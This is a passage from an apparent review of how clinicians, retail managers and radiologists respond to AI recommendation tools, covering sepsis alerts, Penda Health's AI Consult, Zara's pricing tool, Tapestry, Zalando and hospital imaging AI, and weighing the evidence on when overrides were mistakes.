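In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can retrain on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original at the same sites. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13–26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7–14% for the original. The new version's correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians ordered tests or drugs for suspected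 sepsis.

Staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the total but does not make the remaining alerts more accurate. According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version in August 2025 and more than 100 were still using the original.

Clinicians may not notice that the model has improved. At one alert setting at the University of Michigan, 13% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, compared with 12% in the 2021 validation of the original. The new version caught 60% of sepsis cases at that setting, compared with 33% for the original. The two studies defined sepsis differently, so these comparisons are rough. A doctor who judged the tool only by how often its alerts were right would see almost no change, because the main improvement was in cases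 that previously set off no alert.

### TREWS

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) is a sepsis tool developed at Johns Hopkins University. In 2022, *Nature Medicine* published two papers on its use in five hospitals. Henry and colleagues covered adoption, and Adams and colleagues covered outcomes. A companion study, *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022), reports interviews with 20 doctors and nurses at one of the hospitals and repeats the main adoption figures.

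Over two years, TREWS screened 469,419 encounters and issued 31,591 alerts. Clinicians recorded an evaluation of 89% of them, 53% within one hour and 73% within three. For most comparable systems, users respond to 6% to 45% of alerts, or the hospital needs dedicated staff to handle them.

Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the TREWS alerts they evaluated, and they kept responding even though most were not confirmed. In the laboratory, people who saw a forecasting model make mistakes became less willing to use it. One difference is that TREWS users often saw its alerts confirmed. However, the 38% is not an independent measure of accuracy, because the clinician who confirmed the diagnosis had usually just read the alert.

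The screen let the clinician confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it until more information arrived. It listed the measurements that the model had used and starred the most important ones. The software chose these by replacing each value in turn with the average for all patients and calculating how much the predicted risk changed. A doctor who agreed with the alert could order treatment on the same page.

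The people interviewed attached little importance to the stars. They said they had too little time to explore such features, and that knowing how the model reached a result would not change their decisions. Some wrongly thought the tool only checked whether readings had crossed fixed limits. They judged the tool by how it behaved with different patients, what colleagues said about it and published tests. They judged individual alerts by going to look at the patient.

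Clinicians told the developers of TREWS early on that they could check an alert at the bedside only if the patient already had visible signs of a problem, and the hospital's version waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before it raised an alert. The delay gave up some lead time but made alerts easier to check, because a doctor who responded would find a symptom or test result to assess. Henry and colleagues suggest that clinicians may reject predictions that come too early to verify.

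Staff influenced the rollout in other ways too. The team recruited respected clinicians to support the tool, ran it only in the emergency department for about four months, and made changes before extending it to the wards. Team members attended staff meetings, answered questions about the design and added a feedback button. The hospital also switched off its old rule-based sepsis alert. One doctor called that alert "irritating" because it kept prompting for the same blood test even after the doctor had recorded that the patient did not have sepsis.

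These interviews can suggest causes but are weak evidence for them. Everyone interviewed had used TREWS for at least six months and agreed to talk about it, so the sample was unlikely to include people who had given up on the tool. The paper also lists a company, Bayesian Health, among its authors' affiliations.

Adams and colleagues found fewer deaths among sepsis patients whose TREWS alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among those whose alert went unconfirmed for longer, but nobody assigned patients to a quick or slow response. Clinicians may respond fastest when the signs are clear or the ward is quiet, and patients may do better in those circumstances even without an alert. The bias could also run the other way, since the sickest patients get attention first. Adams and colleagues adjusted for differences in severity, but they could adjust only for what was in the record.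 They also compared prompt responses with slow ones, so the study does not show how many patients would have died without TREWS.

### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of AI Consult, which uses a large language model to review the clinician's notes.

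Penda introduced the first version in February 2024. Clinicians had to press a button to ask for feedback, and did so in about 60% of visits. Penda's own reviewers audited 100 cases and gave 85 of the responses one of the top two ratings on a five-point scale. They found no unsafe responses, but many cases of under-reliance.

The second version, launched in January 2025, needs no button. It runs whenever the clinician finishes part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines, and returns one of three colours:

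- green, a tick that means the software found no problem;
- yellow, a bell that the clinician can open or leave alone;
- red, a pop-up about a serious problem, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

The yellow and red alerts come with a reason and a suggested action, but the clinician can leave the decision unchanged. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Vyonne Njeri, a Penda clinical officer, describes seeing a four-month-old boy who she thought had a cold. A yellow alert suggested checking his heart because his heart rate was high. She did a quick check with her stethoscope and heard a sound that led to the diagnosis of a heart defect. Njeri finds the recommendations helpful about half the time and says the rest are seldom wrong.

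Korom and colleagues studied almost 40,000 visits to 15 of the clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. For the other half, the software ran without showing its alerts, so the researchers could count the ones those clinicians would have seen. Penda's main measure was the share of visits "left in red", meaning at least one part of the record still had a red rating at the end.

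At first, clinicians left 35–40% of visits in red whether or not they could see the alerts. Penda reviewed the red alerts and judged them generally good, so its managers went to watch clinicians at work. Heavy use had slowed the software. Some clinicians wrote up their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine, so the advice came too late to use. The software also recommended tests that the clinics could not do. During this period, an infant with low oxygen levels died after the software produced red alerts recommending oxygen. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them. Some advice that clinicians seemed to ignore may have reached them too late or not at all.

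Penda reduced the average response time to under three seconds and changed the instructions for when an alert turned red. From March it also coached clinicians, appointed respected colleagues in each clinic to promote the tool, and discussed real cases where a red alert had helped. Managers told clinicians how often they left visits in red compared with their colleagues, and praised those who did well. The share of visits left in red fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

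Physicians who did not know which clinicians had AI Consult rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. The table shows how much lower the error rate was among clinicians who had it.

| Type of error | First month | After the rollout changed |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% lower | 32% lower |
| Choosing tests | 14% lower | 10% lower |
| Diagnosis | 6% lower | 16% lower |
| Treatment | 4% lower | 13% lower |

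The reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors in the first month were small enough to be due to chance. They were clearer after the changes, although the margins of error for the two periods overlap. Errors remained common. The figures Korom and colleagues report imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%.

The raters saw only the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones. Some of the improvement may therefore have been in record-keeping, especially since history-taking errors fell the most. A clinician who is ranked on unresolved red alerts also has a reason to write whatever turns them yellow. The raters also often disagreed with each other. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis, and the other authors included Penda staff.

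The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. This difference works out to about 48 extra minutes of clinician time for each treatment error avoided, although the same minutes also prevented other kinds of error.

### How many of the ignored warnings were right

A fall in the left-in-red rate shows improvement only if the red ratings were right. For diagnosis, the raters found errors in 46% of visits left in red, 35% of those left in yellow and 21% of those left in green. For treatment, the figures were 68%, 54% and 34%. The colours were therefore informative, but more than half of the visits left in red for diagnosis had no diagnostic error that the raters could find, and about a third of those left in green for treatment had a treatment error. For the choice of tests, the raters found errors in 29% of visits left in red and 31% of those left in green, which is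 no detectable difference, so on this evidence clinicians were not wrong to ignore red alerts about tests.

Some complaints also suggest that clinicians had good reason to override alerts. One clinician wrote that the tool gave a red alert for injected medicine even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. Others asked for advice that accounted for which drugs were available locally.

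*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial in the same clinics, which provides the best evidence on individual decisions. An expert panel reviewed the advice that accompanied 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of it as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought clinicians were justified in ignoring the advice in only 18 of the 232 cases, and in following it only partly in 86 of the 573.

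Most of these bypasses therefore look like under-reliance. The panel may have been somewhat harsh, because the clinicians had examined the patients and the reviewers had not. A clinician might know, for example, that a family could not afford a test and leave this out of the notes. But such unrecorded information would have to be very common to justify most of the other 214 bypasses.

Following more of the advice might not have made a measurable difference to patients. The trial included 9,691 patients, and treatment failed for 2.2% of those whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the rest. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.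 The panel still rated the diagnoses and treatment plans more highly in the group with the tool. The tool also no longer added much time to consultations, which had a median length of 11 minutes in both groups.

### Accuracy, display and rollout

Putting the three tools side by side makes accuracy look decisive in one comparison and less so in the other.

| Tool | How often alerts were right | How staff responded |
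|---|---|---|
| Epic, original version | 12% of flagged stays involved sepsis | Acknowledged 13% of alerts at one health system |
| TREWS | Clinicians confirmed 38% of the alerts they evaluated | Evaluated 89% of alerts |
| AI Consult, red alerts | Panel rated 92% of the advice safe and appropriate | Followed 77% of the advice at least in part |

The table's columns contain different measures from different places, so they cannot show how much of the response was due to accuracy. A clinician who dismissed a TREWS alert could still count as having evaluated it, whereas following advice from AI Consult meant changing a decision. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* attributes much of the success of TREWS to clinicians' involvement in its design, but notes that the two sepsis tools also differed in their training data, what they predicted and the support hospitals gave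 them.

Penda's experience is better evidence that accuracy is not enough to make clinicians act on alerts. Its clinicians used the same underlying model throughout the 2025 study, and Penda's managers thought the red alerts were good even in the month when clinicians with the tool left almost as many visits in red as those without it. Clinicians with the tool later improved. A change in the patients or the season cannot explain this, because the group without the tool worked in the same clinics over the same weeks and did not improve.

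It is hard to tell which of Penda's changes worked, because the company made the software faster, adjusted the alerts, coached its staff and ranked them within a few weeks, all for everyone who had the tool. The left-in-red rate may have halved mainly because advice now appeared before the patient left the room, or mainly because of the rankings. Giving everyone the faster software but coaching only a random half would have separated the effects of the software and the coaching. In the 2026 trial, Penda added no incentives to use the tool, and clinicians still acted at least partly on three-quarters of the red alerts. This suggests that constant pressure was unnecessary, but the trial began days after the coached period ended, in clinics that already had regular audits and feedback.

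The display's contribution is the least certain. Automatic alerts replaced the button, so clinicians no longer had to decide to ask for advice, and Korom and colleagues blame the button for the limited use of the first version. But Penda measured use of the button in one version and unresolved alerts in the other, so the two cannot be compared directly. Clinicians could also acknowledge a red pop-up alert and change nothing. In both Kenya and the TREWS hospitals, the timing of an alert seems to have mattered more than the explanation attached to it. Penda chose a faster model over ones that reason for longer because late advice was of little use.

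### Use after a failed rollout

A convincing study of whether clinicians return to a tool after a failed rollout would follow the same staff while they used the tool, gave up on it and then received a better version. None of these deployments did this, and there is little evidence that clinicians do return.

The hospitals in the 2026 Epic study nearly ran this test. They replaced the original model with a revised one and left the rest of the alert procedure unchanged, so any change in clinicians' responses would have been informative. Wong and colleagues measured how well the revised model predicted sepsis but did not report whether staff paid more attention to it.

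Clinicians at the TREWS hospital accepted a new sepsis alert after years of irritation with an old one, and all those interviewed preferred TREWS. The bad alert evidently had not turned them against all sepsis alerts, and may even have made the new one look better. But TREWS was a different tool with its own name, screen and support team, and the hospital had no records of how staff had responded to the old one.

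Penda's assistant comes closest to a documented recovery. Clinicians had used the first version in only 60% of visits. The company rebuilt it under the same name, then fixed the new version after a poor first month. Negative ratings fell from about 13% of the ratings clinicians gave in the first two weeks to between 4% and 7% afterwards. However, Penda never withdrew the tool, and the poor period lasted only a month, which gave its clinicians little time to form a habit of ignoring the alerts, unlike hospital staff who have had a poor alert for years.

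The recovery also varied among clinicians. The left-in-red rate fell from 20% to zero among those who responded best to the alerts, and most others improved considerably. The clinicians with the highest rates got worse again towards the end of the study despite the coaching, and Korom and colleagues suspect they had disengaged altogether.

It is unclear what would persuade such people, but some TREWS users said they would act on a warning before symptoms appeared if they saw trial evidence, or if they had dismissed an alert and later learned that the patient had sepsis. Clinicians do not always find out what happened to a patient after a shift ends, so a hospital that relaunches a tool may have to show them cases the tool got right. Penda did this by discussing real alerts with its staff, but it never tested the effect of those discussions separately.

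## Two fashion retailers whose staff overrode pricing and stock recommendations

Staff at two fashion companies, Zara and Tapestry, often overrode their recommendation tools without learning later whether they had been right. A blouse goes on sale at one price, so nobody sees what another price would have earned. A doctor who dismisses a sepsis alert, by contrast, sometimes learns later that the patient had sepsis.

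### Zara's old rule and its new tool

Zara, a Spanish chain, holds a clearance sale at the end of each season in every country where it has shops. A sale usually lasts 10 to 12 weeks, and a single country manager decides how far to cut prices each week. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied how these managers responded to a pricing tool that Zara first tried in 2008.

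Managers set sale prices by price group, not by individual garment. A price group consists of all garments of one type that cost the same during the season, such as all the basic tops at €19.95, and these keep a common price throughout the sale. Prices can only go down, and a group that started out more expensive can never become cheaper than one that started below it. If two groups reach the same price, they stay merged until the sale ends.

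Before Zara introduced the tool, its managers worked from a weekly report on the stock and sales of each price group. The report gave the share of the original stock already sold and the run-out time, which is the remaining stock divided by current weekly sales. Zara had no official rule for price cuts, but most managers followed an informal one. They cut a group's price if it would not sell out before the end of the sale, or if they wanted to merge it with another group and have fewer prices to set. They usually aimed to sell at least 90% of the stock.

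Zara wanted the most revenue it could get from stock it had already bought, and selling all of it doesn't always achieve that. Suppose a shop has 100 blouses. At €15 it would sell 70 by the end of the sale and take €1,050. At €10 it would sell all 100 and take €1,000. The higher price is better even if the 30 leftover blouses are worth nothing, yet under the old rule the manager would cut it. Merging groups can also reduce revenue. If 50 dresses would sell out at €25 and another 50 only at €15, separate prices bring in €2,000. Pricing them all at €15 brings in €1,500, and the manager cannot separate them again.

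The new tool forecast demand for each price group and searched for the prices that would bring in the most revenue within Zara's rules. Each week it gave the manager a recommended price and a revenue forecast. If the manager typed in another price, the tool recalculated the forecast. A pilot in two countries raised clearance revenue by 5.8%, and Zara extended the tool to its other countries by 2012. Managers' incentive pay rose with the revenue they generated, so the company expected them to follow the recommendations voluntarily.

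### Adherence in winter 2010

The study's data for the winter 2010 sale cover 56 countries. Zara owned the shops in 34 of them, and managers at its headquarters in Spain set the prices. They had to use the tool but could override it. In the other 22 countries, a franchise company set the prices and could ignore the tool.

| Manager's decision | Company-owned shops | Franchises |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the recommendation | 61.0% | 46.4% |
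| Set a lower price | 22.6% | 38.5% |
| Set a higher price | 16.4% | 15.1% |

Even these adherence figures may overstate how much managers relied on the tool's advice. The tool's median recommended price cut across all countries was zero, so it advised no change at least half the time. A manager who never changed a price would therefore have agreed with it more often than the franchise managers did.

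A common override was to cut a price that the tool had advised leaving alone. The median cut that managers made was about 20%.

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca attribute much of this to status quo bias, a preference for an established way of doing things. The designers of Zara's screen had copied the layout of the weekly reports, so stock levels and run-out times remained prominent and the old way was easy to keep. Managers could check any recommendation against the run-out time within seconds. However, this check tested whether the stock would sell out, so a correct recommendation to hold the price of a slow seller would fail it.

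The layout may also have encouraged salience bias, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever is most noticeable. A pile of unsold clothes is easier to notice than the forecast revenue from a price that has yet to take effect.

### Slow stock and the number of prices

If managers were still applying the old rule, they would have overridden the tool more often when stock was selling slowly. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca tested this on 22,180 pricing decisions from the winter 2010 sale. They used a two-step Heckman regression, which first estimates what makes an override more likely and then what makes it larger. The second step corrects for managers having chosen which prices to override. Both steps adjusted for country, product type and week of the sale.

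In countries with company-owned shops, managers overrode 39.0% of recommendations on average. Each additional week that the stock would last raised the chance of an override by 0.9 percentage points. The gap between the manager's price and the tool's averaged 11.6% of the recommended price, and each additional week widened it by 1.25 points. The results for franchises were similar. These results fit the old rule, but ten more weeks of stock would raise the chance of an override only modestly, from 39% to about 48%, so slow sales account for only part of the overriding.

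The number of prices also affected overrides. At the start of the sale, managers faced more than 200 price groups across the 20 types of women's clothing in the data. In countries with company-owned shops, each additional price group within a type of clothing raised the chance of an override by 2.6 points and widened the gap from the recommended price by the same amount. When managers overrode the tool, they typically ended up with one fewer price group than it had recommended.

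Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that this was rational inattention, which means accepting a worse decision because finding a better one would take too much effort. A manager who merges two price groups has one fewer price to think about each week until the sale ends. But accepting the tool's recommendations would have saved far more effort, and merging saves time only if the manager intends to review every price personally. Workload can therefore explain how managers simplified the reviewing but not why they kept doing it.

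Franchise managers seem to have followed the tool to save effort when there were more price groups. Each additional group made them 1.5 points less likely to override it, although the statistical evidence for this is weaker. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca offer two possible reasons, but the study has no direct evidence for either. Franchise managers may have seen the tool as meant for complicated cases. They also worked apart from one another, while managers at headquarters could compare themselves with colleagues and may have felt they had to prove their worth.

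Price records don't show what a manager was thinking, and Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca say they cannot prove that a particular bias caused the overrides. A manager may have had a better reason to doubt the forecast for a slow-selling group, since it may have been based on fewer recent sales. The old rule also does not easily explain the 42% of overrides in company-owned countries that set a price above the recommended one. Some of these could come from merging, if a manager kept a cheaper group's price up until a more expensive group's price fell to match it, but nobody has counted how many did.

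### Two changes to the screen

For the summer 2011 sale, Zara added its main measure of a sale's success to the tool's screen. The company calls this measure *Y*:

*Y* = 100 × (clearance revenue so far) / (value of the initial stock at full price).

If a country starts the sale with knitwear worth €100,000 at full price and has earned €30,000 from it by week five, *Y* is 30. The value of the initial stock is fixed, so raising *Y* means raising revenue, which is what the tool was built to do. Managers could now see *Y* next to the old measures, but their adherence to the tool's recommendations did not change significantly. A *Y* of 30 means little to someone who does not know what a good figure is at that stage of the sale.

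A year later, Zara added two reference figures next to the current *Y* on the screen: the manager's own *Y* for the same type of clothing in the same week of the previous year, and the final *Y* from that earlier sale. The manager in the example might see 30 now, 27 a year before, and 45 at the end of the earlier sale. After this change, franchise adherence rose by about 9.5 percentage points from its starting level of 46.4%.

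That estimate comes from a difference-in-differences analysis, which subtracts the change in one group from the change in another over the same period. In the simplest version, which adjusts for the number of shops and for experience with the tool, adherence rose by about 8 points in franchise countries and fell by about 1.5 in the others, a difference of 9.4 points. Subtracting removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a season in which demand was easy to forecast, but not the effect of something that happened only to the franchises. If Zara had also sent trainers to its franchise partners in 2012, the analysis couldn't separate the trainers' effect from the one it was meant to estimate.

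Another weakness of the comparison is that every manager received both changes at the same time. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca use the company-owned countries as the comparison group on the grounds that those managers had asked for the changes and helped to design them. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Old Ways of Thinking Cause Managers to Disregard Analytics*, these managers had begun to take *Y* into account before it appeared on the screen. If the new display also raised their adherence, subtracting their increase from the franchises' understates the display's effect on the franchises.

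Still, the franchises do not seem to have been catching up already, since average adherence in both groups stayed level after the first change. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca also reject the idea that the new screen only reminded franchise managers that the tool existed, because the first change should then have worked too. This is a fair argument, but it does not rule out a delayed response to *Y* itself, which the managers had been looking at for a year by then.

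A summary from IESE Business School, where Sáez de Tejada Cuenca works, emphasises that adherence rose among the managers who had overridden the tool most. Franchise managers whose earlier adherence was in the lowest quarter raised it by 15.3 points. Those in the next quarter raised it by 5.5, those in the third did not change, and those in the highest lowered it by 4.7. Part of this pattern is probably regression to the mean. Managers with unusually low adherence in one period tend to rise in the next, whatever is on the screen, and those with unusually high adherence tend to fall. Adherence among franchise managers in the highest quarter also fell by 16 points after the first change, which had no significant effect on average. But regression to the mean cannot easily explain why the franchise average, which had been steadily low, rose after the second change.

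Last year's *Y* does not help a manager check any particular recommendation. A manager who beats it while overriding the tool could take this as proof that the overrides work. If the reference point did raise adherence, it probably did so by shifting managers' attention from stock to revenue, so that a recommendation to hold the price of a slow seller no longer looked wrong. Average adherence was still below 70% after both changes.

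### Tapestry's two models

Zara made its goal easier to read but did not show managers how the tool calculated a price. Tapestry, the New York company behind Coach and Kate Spade, tried a model whose calculation staff could follow. Its allocators decide how many of each product to send to each store. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) compared how allocators used two models that recommended these quantities.

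Brown's article for MIT Sloan, *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, describes the two models. One was interpretable, meaning that a person could see how it reached its answer, and took a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. The other was an opaque machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of data and accounted for promotions and holidays. Each made recommendations for half of the decisions, and both often gave quantities that conflicted with the allocators' first judgement.

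When allocators felt very uncertain about demand, they accepted more recommendations from the opaque model than from the interpretable one, and got better results with it. DeStefano and colleagues had expected the opposite from earlier research on interpretable algorithms. Because the two models performed similarly, the researchers attribute the worse results with the interpretable model to the allocators' overrides. When allocators overruled that model, stores ran out of stock more often, sold fewer items and earned less revenue.

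To find out why, the researchers held 31 interviews with 14 employees, of whom ten were decision-makers, two were managers and two had developed the algorithms. They propose two explanations.

They call one of these overconfident troubleshooting. Allocators look at how the model works, think of a reason its answer must be wrong, and overrule it, but they understand the process less well than they believe. Suppose a store sold six, one and then five of a handbag over three weeks. With weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the formula gives four. An allocator who wanted to send eight can see that the week with one sale lowered the figure, blame the weather that week, and send eight. The explanation may be true, but the allocator looked for it only because the answer was unwelcome, and did not look for a reason the other two weeks might have been unusually good. Allocators can't do this with the opaque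 model because they can't see which week lowered its answer.

The other explanation is social proof, which means taking other people's behaviour as a guide when unsure what to do. The allocators could not inspect the opaque model themselves, but they knew that respected colleagues with the same knowledge and experience had helped to develop and test it. TREWS, the sepsis tool, had similar support from respected clinicians.

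The interviews are good evidence that allocators reasoned in these ways. Brown reports that they often made up stories to connect the interpretable model's inputs with its outputs, then overruled it. But interviews with ten decision-makers from one company can't show how common this was. The researchers also developed both explanations after seeing the result. They conclude that the two factors together made the difference, since the model that allocators could not question was also the one their colleagues had tested. Separating their effects would require four groups, with an interpretable and an opaque model each introduced with and without colleagues' involvement.

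The models also differed in the data they used. An allocator who knew that a holiday was coming had good reason to correct a formula based only on the last three weeks, and less reason to correct a model that already had the holiday in its data. Some of the extra overrides may therefore have been reasonable attempts to add information the formula lacked, even if they turned out badly on average. Because the experiment compared a simple, transparent model with a richer, opaque one, it cannot show what would happen if a company hid or revealed the workings of the same model. A weighted average of three numbers is also much easier to dispute than the reasoning a language model displays.

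*Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* also reports experiments in which people did a prediction task with help from an AI. Making the model interpretable did not reliably increase their trust, while feedback on the outcomes had a larger and more dependable effect. This is a problem for retailers, who can give such feedback only on the option they chose.

An explanation can also give people a sound reason to override. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, studied lending decisions that used an AI's predictions of who would default. When explanations showed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override the recommendation that would have made the most profit. A lender who overrides because they object to discrimination has not made a mistake, even though the decision looks like under-reliance if profit is the only standard. When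 participants' bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations. Other participants undervalued explanations that would have complemented their private information and made their decisions more accurate.

### Whether the overrides were mistakes

One piece of evidence against the managers' overrides at Zara is that the tool's pilot succeeded. Another is that managers overrode the tool more often when stock was high relative to sales. The tool already had both figures, so private information does not explain this pattern well. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca accept that managers sometimes knew about a trend or a special day that the tool did not, but they think this was rare.

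They did not compare the revenue from individual overrides with what the recommended prices would have earned, so they cannot say how many overrides were wrong. Revenue, measured by *Y*, improved between the winter 2010 and winter 2013 sales as adherence rose, but demand, the product range and the managers' experience could all have changed in those three years.

The case that the overrides were costly is also stronger than the case that they were unreasonable. In winter 2010, managers had each used the tool in only 1.3 sales on average. The screen showed them a revenue forecast for their own price and for the recommended one, but both forecasts came from the tool they doubted. A cautious manager could have followed the tool for some types of clothing, ignored it for similar ones and compared the results. Managers who overrode it wherever it contradicted the old rule learned nothing about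 what that rule cost.

Supermarket staff can make a similar mistake. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* examines people who order less than an automated system proposes after a product has run out, which seems to be the wrong adjustment. The proposed explanation is censorship bias. Sales stop when the shelf is empty, so if 30 customers each wanted one unit and the shop had only 20, it records 20 sales. Staff who treat that figure as demand when they order make another empty shelf more likely, and the study finds that the bias harms performance.

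The best evidence on whether price overrides are mistakes comes from Zalando, a large online fashion retailer in Europe. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which the company blocked its managers' price changes on randomly selected groups of products and allowed them on others. The managers did not know about the first experiment, so they could not adjust their behaviour to it.

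Unlike Zara's system, Zalando's applies the algorithm's price unless someone intervenes. The algorithm forecasts demand at 15 levels of discount and chooses the one that should earn the most profit in each country, subject to a revenue target and to limits such as a maximum weekly price change. Category managers, who specialise in one part of the range, can then propose a larger discount but cannot raise a price. They may know about a new fashion that the data do not yet reflect, but their discount applies in every country, so one that suits one country may be too generous in another.

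The first experiment covered 32,897 products in 12 countries and lasted 15 days. To limit the risk to the business, Zalando forecast the difference in profit margin between each manager's price and the algorithm's, and included only the worst half of the managers' changes. Blocking these changes raised prices by about a third. The second experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries, lasted 13 days and blocked every change.

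| Price changes that Zalando blocked | Effect on sales | Effect on revenue | Effect on profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: changes forecast to do badly | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment: all changes | −39% | −38% | −13% (could be chance) |
| Second experiment: worse half by forecast | −27% | −21% | +11% (could be chance) |
| Second experiment: better half by forecast | −50% | −51% | −32% |

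On this evidence, some overrides lost the company money and others made it money. In the second experiment, blocking the better half of the overrides reduced profit on those products by about a third. A company that banned all overrides because the first experiment went well would therefore have blocked good decisions as well as bad ones.

The 237% improvement is less impressive than it looks because it is measured against a total close to zero. With the managers' discounts in place, the products in one half of the first experiment made a loss and those in the other half made a profit, nearly cancelling out. In the second experiment, blocking the worse half of changes, which met the same selection rule, produced a gain of 11%, with a margin of error from a 9% loss to a 30% gain. Huelden and colleagues attribute the lack of a clear result to the smaller sample. The estimate is in the same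 direction as the first experiment's, but the size of the harm from bad overrides remains uncertain.

Both experiments were also short. Zalando's managers sometimes cut a price because they think the company has too much of a product. Blocking the cut may look profitable for two weeks but leave the company with stock it has to sell for less later, and the experiments did not follow the unsold products long enough to show whether this happened.

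Huelden and colleagues attribute the bad overrides mainly to the uniform discounts. In both experiments, prices varied more between countries without the managers' changes. Zara's country managers each set prices for one country, so they could not set uniform discounts across countries, and they were better placed to use local knowledge. Zalando's result therefore does not imply that half of Zara's overrides were justified, though it makes it unlikely that all of them were wrong.

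The good overrides do not necessarily show that managers had private information either, since Zalando's own forecasts had already rated them relatively well. Huelden and colleagues suggest that the algorithm had not chosen those prices itself because its safety limits kept it from changing prices so quickly. A manager who went beyond the limits could then improve on the algorithm's price. An override based on real private information might well fall into the worse half, because the forecast would not include the fact that made it right.

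This is a drawback of Huelden and colleagues' proposal to block overrides with poor forecasts and let the others through. A softer version would ask the manager for a reason before accepting an override with a poor forecast. Zara could have done this in 2010, because its tool already recalculated expected revenue whenever a manager entered a different price. A manager who knew about a local festival could have said so in a sentence, and one who only wanted to clear the stock would have had to explain why that was worth the lost revenue.

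## Radiologists in three departments of one hospital

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, often have tools as opaque as Tapestry's machine-learning model. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied three such tools at a US teaching hospital they call Urbanside. Over ten months from January 2019, they watched 40 radiologists for more than 500 hours and took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses made with and without AI.

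One department used AI to look for lung cancer, another to look for breast cancer, and a third to estimate the maturity of children's bones. All three tools used neural networks, had good published results and gave no reasons for their output. In each department, radiologists formed their own judgement before looking at the tool's result. Only the lung radiologists regularly changed their diagnoses afterwards.

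### Lung cancer

A chest CT scan is a stack of cross-sectional images. The radiologist scrolled through it several times, first in five-millimetre slices and then in one-millimetre slices, looking for nodules, small white spots that may be cancerous. Blood vessels and bits of bone can look much the same in a single slice. After reaching a first opinion, the radiologist clicked an icon, and the tool circled each spot it classified as a nodule.

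In most of the cases that Lebovitz and colleagues observed, the circles did not match the radiologist's findings, usually because the tool had circled something extra. The radiologist then zoomed in on the spot and scrolled through the slices on either side to tell whether it was a nodule, which stops abruptly, or a blood vessel, which continues from one slice to the next. The radiologist also changed the contrast to help judge the spot's density and checked earlier scans to see whether it had grown. One radiologist examined three unexpected circles this way, rejected one and added the other two to his findings.

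Lebovitz and colleagues call these checks "AI interrogation practices", meaning the ways experts relate their own judgement to the AI's. The name is a little misleading, because the radiologists examined the patient's scan, not the software. They could judge whether there seemed to be a nodule inside a circle the tool had drawn, but they never learned why the tool had drawn it.

The checks took extra time, although the study does not report how much. The lung radiologists thought the time was well spent. When the tool stopped working one afternoon, a radiologist messaged the technician, then phoned, and read another case while she waited. She reluctantly finished the first report without the tool, explaining that it sometimes picked up things she had looked at and ignored.

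### Breast cancer

Breast radiologists each assessed more than 100 patients on a typical day and spent less than three minutes on the average case. They searched each mammogram for abnormal tissue and judged whether it was likely to be malignant. They then clicked the mouse to display the tool's marks: a star for a mass, a triangle for calcifications (tiny flecks of calcium that can be an early sign of cancer) and a plus sign for both.

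The tool's marks differed from the radiologist's judgement in the large majority of cases, again mostly because the tool had marked more. Here, radiologists only glanced at the marked area before dismissing it, often because they had already judged it normal or had seen the same thing in an earlier year's image. They also disregarded the tool when it left a worrying area unmarked, and one said that a missing mark could not justify cancelling a biopsy. Nobody timed these second looks, but a three-minute case leaves little time for a long one.

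### Bone age

Doctors use bone age, a measure of how mature a child's skeleton is, when considering growth hormone treatment. The radiologist compared an X-ray of the child's hand with a textbook that has one standard image for each year of age. The tool had already entered its own estimate in the draft report and labeled it normal or abnormal. It gave the age in years and months, which puzzled radiologists who worked in whole years.

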